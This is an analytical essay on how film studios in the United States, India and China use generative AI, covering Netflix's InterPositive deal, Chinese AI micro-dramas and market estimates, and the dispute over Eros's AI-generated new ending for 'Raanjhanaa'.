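The argument is stronger if the alternative is filming abroad or not filming at all. Erwin shot the first season of "House of David" on location in Greece and moved parts of the second to a stage in Los Angeles, a small example of AI helping to bring work back. Los Angeles needs the work, as production jobs there fell by more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, according to Duke University. Few productions used generative AI on this scale for most of that period, so the technology probably explains little of the decline.

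At AI on the Lot, Albert Cheng asked the audience to lobby for tax incentives for AI-assisted productions with small crews, because existing schemes favour large crews. These incentives would help Los Angeles stages and also lower Amazon's costs. But governments usually justify film subsidies by the jobs they support, so the case for subsidising a production is weaker when its crew is smaller.

### Netflix and the best available usage figure

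In March 2026, Netflix bought InterPositive, an AI company that Ben Affleck had founded in 2022. The company had fewer than 20 employees. Netflix didn't disclose the terms at the time, and early reports put the price at up to $600 million. In July, the news agency AFP put it at $587 million in an article that eNCA published as *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026).

TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup* (2026) explains that InterPositive's model learns from a production's own dailies, the raw footage from each day's shooting, and then helps to replace missing shots, correct lighting and improve backgrounds. It does not make films from prompts, so a crew still has to film something first. Netflix paid an unusually high price for a company of that size, which is good evidence that Netflix's managers expect AI to matter, but not that the software already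 works well. In July, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said results from the purchase were still at an early stage.

Sarandos also told investors that Netflix had used generative AI on about 300 titles so far in 2026, mostly in post-production, according to TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year*. This is the closest thing to a public measure of adoption at a large American company, and it is far too high to be consistent with a general refusal to use AI. Netflix also says the technology has been useful before filming, in developing concepts and in previsualization (making rough images to plan shots).

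The number is a weaker measure of how much AI changes a production, because a series in which AI tidied one background could count the same as one in which it made whole sequences. Fortune (2026) reports that Netflix's example of a larger use was 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage in the documentary series "The American Experiment", which the company made twice as fast and at half the cost. That is a small part of the series and of Netflix's content, on which the company spends about $20 billion.

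The count of 300 may also include foreign productions, such as Korean or Indian ones, because Netflix commissions programmes in many countries and AFP's report gives no breakdown by location. Any foreign productions in the count would support the panel as much as its critics. A fair test would be to ask a random sample of productions in several countries which tasks they gave to AI and how many shots it affected. No such survey seems to be public.

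### The older studios

Other American companies made deals soon after Netflix. In early June 2026 Lionsgate took a stake in Runway, which makes video models, and the two agreed to develop projects together. Days later Google invested in the independent studio A24. But AFP reported that Paramount, Universal, Sony, Disney and Warner Bros had "officially stayed on the sidelines".

Studios may be using AI without officially saying so. Alan Pao, whose company NewHollywood.com sells AI tools, said at Cannes that he was already working with studios such as Disney on storyboards, accounting and scheduling. Pao has a reason to advertise a famous client, but a cautious studio would try these uses first because they put nothing synthetic on the screen. Audiences wouldn't notice, and the studio would have little reason to announce it.

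At a finance conference in March 2026, Paramount's head, David Ellison, suggested that AI could let the studio make a film 15 or 20 times, test the versions on audiences and learn what worked, according to *David Ellison’s AI Plan* (Barmack, 2026). No studio could afford to do that with conventional filming. By October, when Barmack was writing, Ellison's Skydance was combining Paramount and Warner Bros, with about $80 billion of debt, which gave him a strong reason to look for savings. His father's company, Oracle, is also investing heavily in data centres for AI.

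Barmack expects the changes to begin in the back office and predicts that every union and director will oppose the plan for multiple versions. Some surely won't, but the plan would weaken a director's control far more than an AI backdrop does. Barmack's account also shows how a studio chief can be among the most enthusiastic people in the world about AI while the studio releases nothing that looks unusual.

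### American stakes in foreign AI

American and foreign companies own parts of each other and use each other's tools, although the panel treated them as rivals. Disney owns a little over a third of JioStar, the company that released "Mahabharat", because it merged its Indian television and streaming business with that of the conglomerate Reliance in 2024. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also back AI film-making in India. If Indian AI productions succeed, some of the profit will go to these American companies.

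Technology and money also flow the other way. Erwin made the Red Sea in "Moses", an American series for an American streaming service, partly with a model from the Chinese company Kling AI. His other supplier was Luma, whose announcement of Innovative Dreams lists Amazon's cloud division, Nvidia and HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, among Luma's investors (Luma, 2026). This makes it difficult to credit "Moses" to one country in a contest over AI.

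This weakens the claim that American companies are being left behind, but it does much less for American workers. Disney can profit from a series made in Mumbai without hiring anyone in Burbank, and as a minority shareholder in JioStar it doesn't necessarily choose what the company makes or learn how its artists work. AI could also take work away from India. Because labour is cheaper there, American productions have long hired Indian companies for rotoscoping, the slow job of tracing around figures so that effects artists can separate them from the background. If software does this in Los Angeles instead, the foreign workers who the panel thought were pulling ahead will lose some of their work to American adoption of AI.

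### Who is still averse

Film-makers are more divided over AI than the famous refusals suggest. Martin Scorsese has started using AI for previsualization. Peter Jackson said at Cannes that he saw it as another special effect and didn't dislike it "at all". Darren Aronofsky's studio has released AI-generated shorts about the American Revolution, which divided other artists. Also at Cannes, Seth Rogen said that anyone whose instinct was to write with AI shouldn't be a writer, and Guillermo del Toro attacked the idea that an app could make art. Del Toro had made his "Frankenstein" for Netflix, so a company that is enthusiastic about AI can still employ a director who rejects it.

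Scott Mann, co-founder of the AI company Flawless, claimed at Cannes that "everyone" was using assistive tools, meaning tools for things like dubbing and matching an actor's lips to new lines, but that many were reluctant to admit it. The director Catherine Hardwicke said many directors already used AI for backdrops and previsualization, according to Semafor's *Filmmakers tout AI’s use in Hollywood*. Mann sells such tools, and Hardwicke was describing people she knew, so "everyone" should not be taken literally.

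Filmmakers have an obvious reason to be discreet about using AI. Critics attacked the 2024 film "The Brutalist" for using it to refine two actors' accents and create architectural drawings, and the director had to defend himself. Such discretion makes AI use look rarer than it is, while companies with tools to sell or shareholders to impress make it look more common. Interviews and press releases aren't enough to tell which effect is larger.

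"Aversion" doesn't describe the position of IATSE, the crews' union, very well either. In its 2023 principles, the union accepts AI as a tool for members as long as they don't lose their jobs to it. Many workers may hold harsher views than their union. But someone can use AI to clean up a shot and still fear, without contradiction, that a studio will use it to halve the crew.

"Aversion" still describes much of what American artists say in public about AI, and some of what they do. In 2026 it poorly described management at Amazon, Netflix, Lionsgate and Paramount, and was a doubtful description of the studios that had made no announcement.

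The panel's claims about AI-generated productions were better supported. "Moses", "House of David" and the Netflix documentary are all AI-assisted, whereas JioStar had put its own name to a fully AI-generated season. Amazon's children's series may come closer to being fully AI-generated, depending on how much of the animation artists draw, but as of May 2026 they had only been commissioned.

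## How far studios in India and China have gone, and why

JioStar released "Mahabharat", but a studio called Galleri5 made it. Galleri5 is the AI arm of Collective Artists Network, a talent agency for Bollywood stars. A Reuters investigation from April 2026 features Galleri5. Reporters visited two AI studios, tried film-making tools and interviewed 25 people. The Business Standard ran the investigation as *AI is rewiring the world's most prolific film industry*. It is better evidence for the panel's claim than anything the panelists offered, though many of its numbers come from companies describing their own work.

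### How Galleri5 makes a film

A director who only types instructions into a video model has little control over a character's movements and facial expressions. Galleri5 gets more control by recording actors. Sensors in their suits capture their body movements as 3D data, while smartphones record their facial expressions. The studio then feeds both recordings into its AI software, which uses them as a guide when generating the characters.

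Effects companies have used motion capture for decades. In the conventional process, artists then build each character as a 3D model, light it and render it. Galleri5 has AI generate the character instead. So a company can call a production AI-generated and still employ actors, although viewers never see their faces.

Rahul Regulapati, who runs Galleri5, told Reuters that AI had cut production costs to a fifth and production time to a quarter of what they used to be. These are the company's own figures, and he limited the cost claim to "genres such as mythology and fantasy". A mythological epic needs palaces, armies and gods in flight, which are expensive to build or animate. AI would save much less on a family drama set in a Mumbai flat.

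It is also unclear what Regulapati is comparing the new costs with. Vijay Subramaniam, Collective's founder, told The Hollywood Reporter India that everything would change if AI let a director tell a $200 million story for $50 million. But he also said that nobody could realistically make a $200 million film in India, because the country has too few screens to support one. In that case, the $50 million would be extra spending on a film that would not otherwise have been made, and nobody would actually save $150 million. The savings on "House of David" have the same weakness.

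The consulting firm EY expects far less from AI for Indian media and entertainment companies as a whole. According to The Business Standard, it thinks AI could cut their costs by 15% and raise their revenue by 10% over the medium term. That doesn't contradict Regulapati, since most of those companies' spending isn't on animating stories about gods. Microsoft provides computing power for Collective's AI work. If Microsoft charges Collective less than its usual price, other studios may not be able to match Galleri5's costs.

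Many of the most ambitious Indian projects were still plans when Reuters investigated. Collective intended to make eight AI-generated titles about deities such as Krishna and Kali. Abundantia Entertainment, a Bollywood production house, had announced an $11 million investment in an AI studio. Its founder, Vikram Malhotra, expected content "generated or assisted by AI" to bring in a third of the company's revenue within three years. That could include a film with live actors and a few AI backgrounds. Dominic Lees, who researches AI and film at the University of Reading, said AI film-making would shift to India if its film-makers "can deliver".

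### AI in conventional Indian films

Semafor's *Bollywood embraces AI tools for moviemaking* (2026) describes Indian adoption as much faster than Hollywood's but gives no rate for either. The closest thing to a rate comes from Dipankar Mukherjee, head of the Mumbai company Studio Blo, who told The Hollywood Reporter India that about 80% of Indian films already use AI extensively in previsualization. His company has a previsualization product that takes a director's shot breakdown and answers to questions about the characters and locations, and produces a storyboard the director can refine.

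Even if 80% is right, there's no American percentage to compare it with, and Catherine Hardwicke described the same habit among directors she knew.

The individual Indian examples would hardly be unusual in Hollywood either. On the action film "Jigra", Sidharth Meer's team used face-tracking software to enhance Alia Bhatt's eyes, which once would have required tracing them frame by frame. The cinematographer Siddharth Diwan couldn't describe the golden moonlight he wanted for a mythological epic, so he generated pictures of it. India's lead over Hollywood is much clearer in AI-generated productions than in AI-assisted ones.

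### Dubbing

Dubbing may be an exception, because Indian studios need it more than American ones do. India has 22 official languages and hundreds of dialects, so a film has to be dubbed to become a national hit. Audiences have long complained that the actors' lips don't match the words.

NeuralGarage, a start-up in Bengaluru, makes software that matches actors' mouth movements to dubbed dialogue. Its co-founder Subhabrata Debnath showed Reuters a clip of a character speaking English and added a German soundtrack. Within minutes, the character's lips and jaw were moving in time with the German. The software changes the rest of the performance as little as possible. Yash Raj Films used it on the Hindi action film "War 2" so that Hrithik Roshan appears to speak Telugu, a language of southern India.

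Voice cloning software copies an actor's voice and uses it to speak the translated lines. The director M. G. Srinivas used it on the film "Ghost" to dub Shiva Rajkumar's Kannada dialogue into three other languages. He told The Hollywood Reporter India that audiences couldn't tell the difference, though he has since co-founded an AI dubbing company. JioHotstar, JioStar's streaming service, plans to use voice cloning and lip-syncing together across its library of films, series and sports commentary, which would threaten the work of many voice artists.

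Scott Mann's company Flawless sells similar tools in the United States, but American studios can already reach most of their home market in English. A Hindi film dubbed well into Telugu and Tamil can reach a much larger share of the Indian market than it could in Hindi alone. SAG-AFTRA's new consent rule for dubbing will also add a step for American studios that Indian studios don't face.

### How a manju is made

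Reuters said Indian studios were using AI on a scale "unseen elsewhere". That may be true of feature films, but Chinese companies make far more AI-generated drama than Indian ones if series made for phones count.

A manju is a micro-drama in the style of an animated comic. Huanqiu's *从“拼量”到“提质”* explains that makers usually start with a comic or web novel and turn it into storyboard frames, then animate the frames and add voices, sound effects and music. A team of ten made one series, "明日周一" ("Tomorrow Is Monday"), in 45 days.

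AI can now do much of this work. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* describes a company where former animators, camera crew and effects workers are building systems that write scripts, draw storyboards, and generate and revise shots.

In AI-generated video, a character's face often changes between shots. Panda Shorts' *Tech Chooses for Us, But We Crave Aliveness* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to give the model reference pictures of the character to follow in every scene. Seedance 2.0, from ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), and Kling 3.0, from its rival Kuaishou, both work this way. Amazon built Project Nara partly to solve the same problem.

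Estimates of the cost differ enormously, mostly because they count different things:

- Panda Shorts' *100,000 Titles, a Production Frenzy* (2026) gives an official estimate for one tool of as little as 10 yuan, about $1.50, per minute of animation during promotions. That appears to be the price of the software alone.
- The brokerage Soochow Securities estimates 1,000 to 2,500 yuan a minute, about half of what it cost before, according to Xiao, in *AI animated micro-dramas fuel new race among China's video platforms*.
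- One studio reported making an AI drama in under five days for about a tenth of the cost of a live-action one, according to Caixin Global's *China's Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026).
- A company in Xi'an gave a more modest saving in the Gansu provincial government's *AI redefines China's booming micro drama industry*. Its AI dramas cost just over 100,000 yuan, compared with several hundred thousand for live action of the same length.

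Promoters sometimes leave out the largest expense. The makers of "Huo Qubing", about a Han dynasty general, advertised a cost of 3,000 yuan, which excluded the salaries of a crew of 20, according to The Standard's *Short AI films shake up micro drama industry*.

### Who pays

ENDATA (2026), a Chinese entertainment-data company, lists three ways manju earn money. On short-video apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, people mostly watch for free and advertisers pay. Other services charge viewers to unlock episodes, which requires heavy spending on advertising to find people willing to pay. Long-video platforms such as iQIYI share membership income with producers based on how long members watch.

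The free model has been growing fastest, and it suits small studios. Lawyers at Haiwen & Partners explain in Chambers' *Media & Entertainment 2026* (2026) that the platform pays for marketing and gives the producer a guaranteed fee plus a share of the advertising revenue. That share depends on how long people watch and whether they finish. A producer told Xiao that a free AI title with 10 million views typically made a profit of about 100,000 yuan, and a paid one two or three times as much. Only about a fifth of live-action micro-dramas broke even. The market was much smaller when Xiao wrote, and the many new titles released since then may have made 10 million views harder to get.

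ByteDance is involved at nearly every stage. It owns a web-novel service that supplies stories, the Seedance model, the Douyin and Hongguo apps on which people watch the dramas, and the system that sells the advertising. In February 2026 it cancelled its subsidies for live-action dramas, according to Caixin Global's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026). Kuaishou had already offered makers of AI manju cash, free use of its AI tools and help in reaching viewers. No American studio has built anything like this for outside film-makers, and Amazon's fund, which began with three series, is far smaller.

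Chinese governments help too. The Next Web's *China built the AI content factory that Silicon Valley imagined* reports that local authorities pay up to two million yuan per drama. Linping, in Zhejiang province, has set aside more than 100 million yuan for content creators, and a purpose-built park in Chongqing hosts over 300 production crews a year.

Much of this state support is for micro-dramas of any kind, although The Next Web presents it as support for AI drama. A park full of sets, for example, is of no use to a fully AI-generated series. Some support does go to technology firms, since companies that qualify as high-tech, such as AI effects studios, pay corporate income tax at 15%.

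The government also restricts the industry. Dramas that cost more than a million yuan need provincial approval, and regulators have removed over 25,000 episodes for breaking content rules. In June 2026 they published draft measures that would introduce distribution permits for micro-dramas. Studios in Los Angeles don't need a permit for their stories, though they do have to negotiate with unions about AI.

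### How big the industry is

Stephan Vladimir Bugaj put China's AI animation industry at $20 billion. Most reports on the subject rely on the research firm DataEye, whose *2025年微短剧行业数据报告* (a report on micro-dramas in 2025) estimates the market for manju, or animated micro-dramas, at nearly 20 billion yuan, just under $3 billion. iiMedia Research's *2025-2026年中国AI漫剧行业趋势白皮书* has a similar estimate, and the lawyers at Haiwen give about 16.8 billion yuan for AI-generated short dramas.

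The market for AI short dramas has grown quickly since then. In the China Securities Journal article *AI短剧半年规模超220亿 产业爆发重塑内容生产逻辑*, Yang (杨, 2026) reports DataEye's later estimates that it passed 22 billion yuan between January and May 2026 and might reach 40 billion over the full year. The table converts the main estimates at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Billion yuan | Billion dollars |
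|---|---|---|---|
| iiMedia Research | Animated micro-dramas, 2025 | 19 | 2.8 |
| DataEye | Manju, 2025 | nearly 20 | under 3 |
| Yang | AI short dramas, January to May 2026 | over 22 | 3.2 |
| Yang | AI short dramas, 2026 (forecast) | 40 | 5.9 |
| DataEye | All micro-dramas and manju, 2025 | 100 | 14.7 |
| DataEye | All micro-dramas and manju, 2026 (forecast) | 121 | 17.8 |

Even the forecast for all of 2026 is less than a third of Bugaj's figure. DataEye's manju estimate is close to 20 billion yuan, so someone may have mistaken yuan for dollars. Bugaj or his source may instead have used a figure for all micro-dramas, including those with human actors, which could easily round to $20 billion. There isn't enough evidence to say which happened.

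DataEye overstates the size of micro-dramas relative to Chinese cinema. It compares the 100 billion yuan micro-drama market with cinema's box office of 51.8 billion yuan and concludes that micro-dramas are nearly twice as large. Box office counts only ticket sales, but a note in DataEye's report explains that the figure for free micro-dramas, more than half of the total, includes money that platforms invest as well as advertising revenue.

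English-language reports also add errors. Chinese writers count large sums in units of 10,000 and 100 million, so a translator can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For example, "220亿" is 22 billion. Chambers puts ticket revenue from large Chinese concerts in 2025 at 295.58 billion yuan from nearly 38 million people. That would be almost 7,800 yuan, or more than $1,100, per person, so the true revenue is probably a tenth of the reported figure.

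Reports also disagree about what one widely repeated statistic measures. The Next Web reports that AI-generated titles made up 38% of the top 100 micro-dramas in January 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. The Standard reports much the same, and The Ankler, an American entertainment newsletter, describes the 38% as a share of "China's top titles". ECNS's *AI-generated 'digital human' dramas gain traction in China* (2026) reports more specifically that dramas with lifelike AI "digital humans" made up 38% of the top 100 manju. If ECNS is right, the statistic describes a change of style among manju and doesn't show how AI dramas fared against live action.

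The same change of style shows in later numbers from Yang. By June 2026, more than 70% of AI dramas on Douyin had lifelike human characters, and less than 28% were 2D or 3D manju. "AI animation" was already a poor description of the industry when Bugaj spoke, because most of its output was made to look like live action.

Counts of titles depend less on how revenue is defined, but they also vary. DataEye counted more than 60,000 new manju on Douyin in 2025, while Zhang (张) cites another tracker's count of 37,583 in *AI漫剧市场大爆发 上市公司争相掘金*. Estimates for 2026 are much higher. Caixin Global reports that AI produced more than 95% of the 128,000 new micro-dramas in the first quarter, and Yang gives 221,900 new AI dramas on Douyin in the first half of the year.

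Nothing in the United States comes close to that output, so the panel was clearly right about China on AI-generated drama. Very few of these dramas find a large audience, however. Only 1,055 of the 221,900, about one in 210, passed 100 million plays. AI dramas' share of titles is also a poor guide to their share of viewing, because a studio that can make a drama in five days will add titles faster than one that needs six weeks.

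### Why companies there moved faster

The usual explanation is that Hollywood has strong unions while India and China don't, and there is a good deal of truth in it. China has no established system of collective bargaining for actors, writers or directors, and its rules don't support strikes. India's screenwriters' union, the Screenwriters Association, wants companies to get writers' consent and pay them before training AI on their work. That is close to the WGA's position, but the Indian union can't make studios agree to it.

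Contracts give Indian studios even more freedom. The Mumbai lawyer Priyanka Khimani told The Hollywood Reporter India that actors and directors often work for hire, so the studio is the first owner of what they create. Most agreements also let the studio use the work in any format or technology, including those not yet invented. That is why Eros could probably change the ending of "Raanjhanaa" legally. The guild agreements allow American studios much less freedom.

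Chinese performers have some protection. According to Chambers, the Beijing Internet Court has held that an AI-made character can infringe an actor's rights if viewers recognise the actor, even when the likeness is imperfect. iQIYI has signed agreements with more than 100 artists to use their faces, voices and performances in particular projects and roles. But actors have no claim when a producer replaces them with an invented face that doesn't copy them.

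Weak unions explain why Indian and Chinese companies face fewer obstacles to making AI-generated productions, but not why they want them. An American company that hasn't signed a guild contract can already make such productions, as Genvid did with "The Seeker". Few have tried to do so on a large scale, so other causes must matter too.

Tight budgets are one reason for studios to use AI, but they can't explain much of the difference between countries, because Hollywood has them too. Indian cinemas sold 832 million tickets in 2025, down from 1.03 billion in 2019, and box-office revenue reached a record only with the help of higher prices and a handful of hits. Eros's Indian unit reported a 44% fall in annual revenue before the company began looking through its 3,000 titles for films to adapt with AI. Paramount's debts give David Ellison a similar motive to use AI.

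Genre probably explains more. The Indian director Anurag Kashyap, who worries about the lack of limits on AI, told Reuters that studios would use it for mythological films because "our audience is a sucker for it". Similar stories are popular in China, where DataEye classes 11 of the 20 manju that gained the most plays on Douyin in 2025 as fantasy about gods and immortals. These stories need expensive spectacle, and viewers can't compare the gods on screen with real ones. A conversation in a kitchen is harder to make lifelike, and AI saves less money on it.

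The last factor is that Chinese studios have a reliable buyer in the country's platforms. A small Chinese studio can upload an AI-generated series to an app with hundreds of millions of users, while a similar American studio has to find an audience or persuade a streaming service to take the series. The Chinese app's owner also sells the advertising and may have supplied the video model.

### Whether this is a difference in attitude

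Most of these causes have little to do with attitudes to AI, which were the panel's theme. An Indian studio may use AI because its contracts allow it and AI suits its genre, without having a warmer view of the technology than an American studio. Albert Cheng at Amazon and David Ellison at Paramount sound at least as keen as Regulapati, but unlike Regulapati they have to deal with the guilds.

The speed of the change in China also suggests that money drove it more than opinion did. In 2025, crews filled Hengdian, a film town in Zhejiang, where an actor such as Cheng Qiao could earn 800 to 1,500 yuan a day. The work disappeared after the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026, according to Caixin Global. Attitudes rarely change that quickly, but live-action subsidies ended that month, and new tools made AI production much cheaper.

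Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (张, 蒋, 2026) estimated in *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, a Peking University report, that micro-dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025. The number of AI titles made in China reflects the decisions of producers and platforms, not the views of actors like Cheng Qiao, so it doesn't show that the country's artists have embraced AI.

Attitudes may still explain part of the gap. The Hollywood Reporter India found that most of the country's film-makers were openly enthusiastic about AI, except for a few established directors. In January 2026 China's state broadcaster made its own AI comic drama, a sign to producers that the technology was respectable. Jorge Gutierrez might have kept his Amazon project if he had worked in Mumbai. Public disapproval discourages film-makers from using AI even where no contract forbids it, and those in America seem to face more of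 it.

### Phone dramas and Hollywood features

China's lead matters to young Americans only if its phone micro-dramas compete with what they hope to make. In China, micro-dramas do compete with other entertainment for people's time. The micro-drama app Hongguo had 245 million monthly users in October 2025, and DataEye reports that users averaged more than two hours a day on it.

Abroad, the business is smaller but growing quickly. Chambers puts the overseas revenue of Chinese short-drama apps at $3.24 billion in 2025, nearly three times the previous year's. Most of that revenue came before AI took over production, so it shows demand for the format more than for AI. ReelShort, one of the leading apps in the United States, had revenue of about $400 million in 2024 but still lost money because of its marketing costs.

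Yang reports that spending on TikTok advertisements for AI dramas in North America rose by 954% between the start of 2026 and May, and treats such increases as a sign that foreign audiences accept the dramas. But the figure measures what sellers spent to attract viewers, and the starting amount isn't given, so spending could still be small even after a tenfold rise. To win foreign viewers, Chinese companies once translated the subtitles of an old drama or swapped the actors' faces. Now they can use AI to change the characters' appearance and the whole cultural setting.

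Among Americans, this probably most threatens those who act in or film micro-dramas in the United States. Someone who wants to direct features is in a different business, with different buyers, longer schedules and audiences who buy tickets.

That could change if the methods spread. The Ankler argues that if one person with a laptop can make a successful micro-drama, every format in Hollywood may eventually face the same pressure. Hao Cheng, who works on new technology at the Chinese broadcaster Mango TV, told Yang he expected people who already had professional training to produce cinema-quality AI work within a year or two. He distinguished tools that give a skilled person complete control from automated tools that quickly produce work worth 60 or 70 marks out of 100. Makers using the automated tools compete over tiny differences in price. Most of the 221,900 dramas were presumably made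 with automated tools, and making hundreds of them may not teach anyone how to direct a feature.

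## Whether artists and audiences abroad accept AI productions

Companies such as JioStar and ByteDance want AI productions. Cheng wrote that artists abroad were embracing the technology too, and Bugaj told him that Indian viewers didn't mind it. The companies' actions are poor evidence for either claim, because a company can overrule its artists or release something that viewers dislike. Eros changed the ending of "Raanjhanaa" against the wishes of its director and star, and "Mahabharat" attracted complaints as well as viewers.

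### The new ending of "Raanjhanaa"

In "Raanjhanaa", a Hindi film from 2013, the Tamil star Dhanush plays Kundan, a Hindu man who has loved a Muslim woman, Zoya (Sonam Kapoor), all his life. Zoya loves someone else and has political ambitions. Kundan lies and makes sacrifices in pursuing her, and he is assassinated at the end. According to The Hollywood Reporter India, the film cost about $3.5 million, earned $11 million in Indian cinemas and became something of a cult classic.

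In July 2025 news broke that Eros, the film's producer, planned to re-release the Tamil version, "Ambikapathy", with a happy ending. The new version reached cinemas on 1 August. AI generated the whole closing sequence, in which Kundan wakes up in a hospital bed and smiles.

The director, Aanand L. Rai, called this "artistic vandalism". He said Eros had gone ahead without his consent even though he had written to the company (The Week, *Eros responds to Aanand L Rai's statement*, 2025). He also dissociated himself from what he called a "reckless and dystopian experiment" (South First, *Anand L Rai upset over AI ending in Tamil version of 'Raanjhanaa'*, 2025).

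Rai gave his reasons in The Hollywood Reporter India's *Aanand L Rai On AI-Altered Ending of 'Raanjhanaa'*. He accepted that Eros owned the film and could keep making money from it, but asked, "Why tamper?" He said that an actor who knows his character will die prepares the whole performance with that death in mind. A new ending therefore changes the meaning of scenes that Eros left alone. Rai wanted directors and writers to have contracts that forbid altering a finished film, with AI or any other technology, without their consent.

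His point about acting would also apply to an ending that Eros had filmed with cameras. But Eros would then have needed Dhanush on set, and he could have stopped the project by refusing to appear. AI let Eros proceed without him. Rai says nobody imagined such a thing when they made the film, which would explain why he and Dhanush had no contract clause they could use to stop it.

Dhanush objected publicly two days after the release. The Hollywood Reporter India's *Dhanush Criticises Altered 'Raanjhanaa' Climax* (2025) quotes his statement that it was "not the film I committed to 12 years ago" and reports that he asked for stricter regulation. He also said Eros had proceeded despite his "clear objection". Eros replied that its representative had discussed the changes with his team and had received "no formal objection" before the release, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *'Raanjhanaa':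 Eros Says 'No Formal Objection' Was Communicated By Dhanush's Team* (2025), but it didn't say that he had agreed. The two accounts could both be true if his team objected in conversation but not in writing.

Eros defended itself more fully in Bollywood Hungama's *Raanjhanaa AI-ending row*, saying it had paid for the film, owned it outright and left the original available everywhere. It said a human team had directed the new ending and used AI only as a tool. Pradeep Dwivedi, the group's chief executive, later told The Hollywood Reporter India that Eros had labelled the new version clearly and never meant it to replace the original. He conceded that the company had learned something about communication, and that films are "emotional memories" as well as property.

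Rai and Dhanush object that Eros used their work, including Dhanush's face, to tell a story that neither of them had agreed to tell. Viewers who dislike the happy ending can still watch the sad one, so the public has lost nothing, but that doesn't address their objection.

The two sides were also fighting about money. When the row began, Eros and Rai's company, Colour Yellow, already had a case before India's company law tribunal. On 25 July 2025 Eros sent a legal notice about "Tere Ishk Mein", a new film by Rai that also stars Dhanush, because it thought the promotional material took advantage of "Raanjhanaa". The Hollywood Reporter India's *Aanand L Rai Addresses ₹84 Crore Lawsuit Filed By Eros* (2026) reports that Eros sued for 840 million rupees in January 2026. In April the tribunal disposed of Eros's petition against Colour Yellow and called it "vexatious", according to Film Information's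 *NCLT Disposes of Eros' Company Petition Against Aanand L. Rai's Company* (2026). Neither case is about the AI ending, but they show that Rai had other reasons to be angry with Eros. A director on better terms with a producer might have objected more quietly.

### Who can object under Indian law

Indian copyright law treats the producer as a film's author and defines the producer as whoever takes the "initiative and responsibility" for making it. SpicyIP's *Raanjhanaa on the Big Screen (Again)* (2025), from a blog on Indian intellectual property law, explains why this gives Rai so little legal protection. Authors have moral rights, which let them claim credit for a work and object to distortions that harm their honour or reputation, even after selling the copyright. A director who isn't legally an author doesn't have these rights. In 2010 the government proposed making the principal director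 a joint author, but dropped the idea. High courts in Bombay and Delhi have since refused to recognise directors' moral rights.

SpicyIP therefore calls Rai's legal claim a "non-starter". It adds that he might fail even if directors had moral rights, because he complains that the new ending changes the film's meaning, not that it damages his reputation. Eros also says the original contracts waived moral rights.

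Madhavi Divan, a senior advocate, disagrees. In Bar and Bench's *Remake or rip-off*, she argues that a director has moral rights even without being the film's legal author, and that changing a classic film could violate the public's interest in its cultural heritage. She relies partly on a Delhi judgment that protected an artist whose mural the government had commissioned. But that artist was the mural's author, so the case is weak support for a director's claim. The two rulings that SpicyIP cites are closer to Rai's situation.

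Divan's argument is more promising for Dhanush. Section 38B of the Copyright Act lets performers object if someone alters a performance in a way that harms their image or reputation. She also thinks that replacing an actor with a simulation can violate his right to profit from his likeness, since he loses the paid work. Vij and Ganesh (2025) are less hopeful about Section 38B because it covers only harm to reputation. Dhanush would have to convince a judge that an ending in which his character survives an assassination damaged his reputation. He and Rai were considering legal action, according to NDTV's *Director Aanand L Rai And Dhanush Mull Legal Action*, but no court seems to have ruled on the ending.

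The panel's contrast between Hollywood and the rest of the world doesn't fit the law very well. Vij and Ganesh point out that Britain, the European Union and Australia all recognise directors as authors, so a producer there would find it harder to do what Eros did. American copyright law usually treats the company as the author, much as Indian law does. American directors and actors are better protected than Rai and Dhanush mostly because of their guild contracts.

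### What the ticket sales show

PVR Inox, India's largest cinema chain, sold 35% of the available tickets for the Tamil "Raanjhanaa" in August 2025, according to the Reuters investigation in The Business Standard. The chain's average for the year was about 23%. That is a good result for a 12-year-old film and shows that the stars' anger didn't keep people away.

The percentage of seats filled doesn't show that audiences liked the new ending, since they bought their tickets before seeing it. Some were curious about the dispute, and others may have wanted to see Dhanush on the big screen again. The percentage also depends on how many seats the chain offered, and a film with only a few showings can fill them more easily. A better comparison would be a re-release of the same film with its original ending in similar cinemas.

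Many fans attacked the altered film on social media, while some who saw it preferred the happy ending, according to The Hollywood Reporter India. Rai told the news agency AFP that fans had reacted more strongly against the AI version than he had, according to Dawn's *Bollywood reels as AI rewrites endings and reimagines epics* (2025), though he naturally heard most from people who agreed with him. Eros could reasonably conclude from these reactions that an altered film will sell, and its review of 3,000 older titles suggests that the company did conclude this.

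### Indian film-makers for and against

Vijay Subramaniam, whose Collective Artists Network produced "Mahabharat", disagreed with Eros. He told The Hollywood Reporter India, in *Vijay Subramaniam Calls Out AI-altered Cinema*, that changing another film-maker's work was "theft", even when the company doing it owned the rights. He said he avoids the problem by adapting ancient epics, which belong to everyone.

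This resolves the issue for the stories but not for the pictures the AI models were trained on. Still, one of India's most committed AI producers agrees with Rai about consent, which shows that an enthusiast for AI can object to some uses of it as strongly as a sceptic.

Other film-makers have objected to Subramaniam's own AI film. In August 2025, days after the "Raanjhanaa" re-release, his company announced "Chiranjeevi Hanuman – The Eternal", which it billed as India's first feature film made entirely with AI. The director Vikramaditya Motwane asked on social media who needed writers and directors any more. According to Outlook India's *Anurag Kashyap Blasts Producer Of AI-Generated Film Chiranjeevi Hanuman*, Kashyap wrote that Collective represented artists, writers and directors and was now making a film with AI. He urged any client with "a spine" to question Subramaniam or leave.

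Kashyap was pointing to a real conflict of interest. An agent is supposed to find work for clients, and Collective now also runs a studio that could do without some of them. Subramaniam replied in The Hollywood Reporter India's *Vijay Subramaniam on AI 'Mahabharat'* that AI would make his clients more money. He tells actors to imagine working 700 days a year, apparently meaning they could license AI versions of themselves for jobs such as promotional greetings. That might suit a star whose face sells products, but it offers much less to writers or to actors whose likenesses nobody would license.

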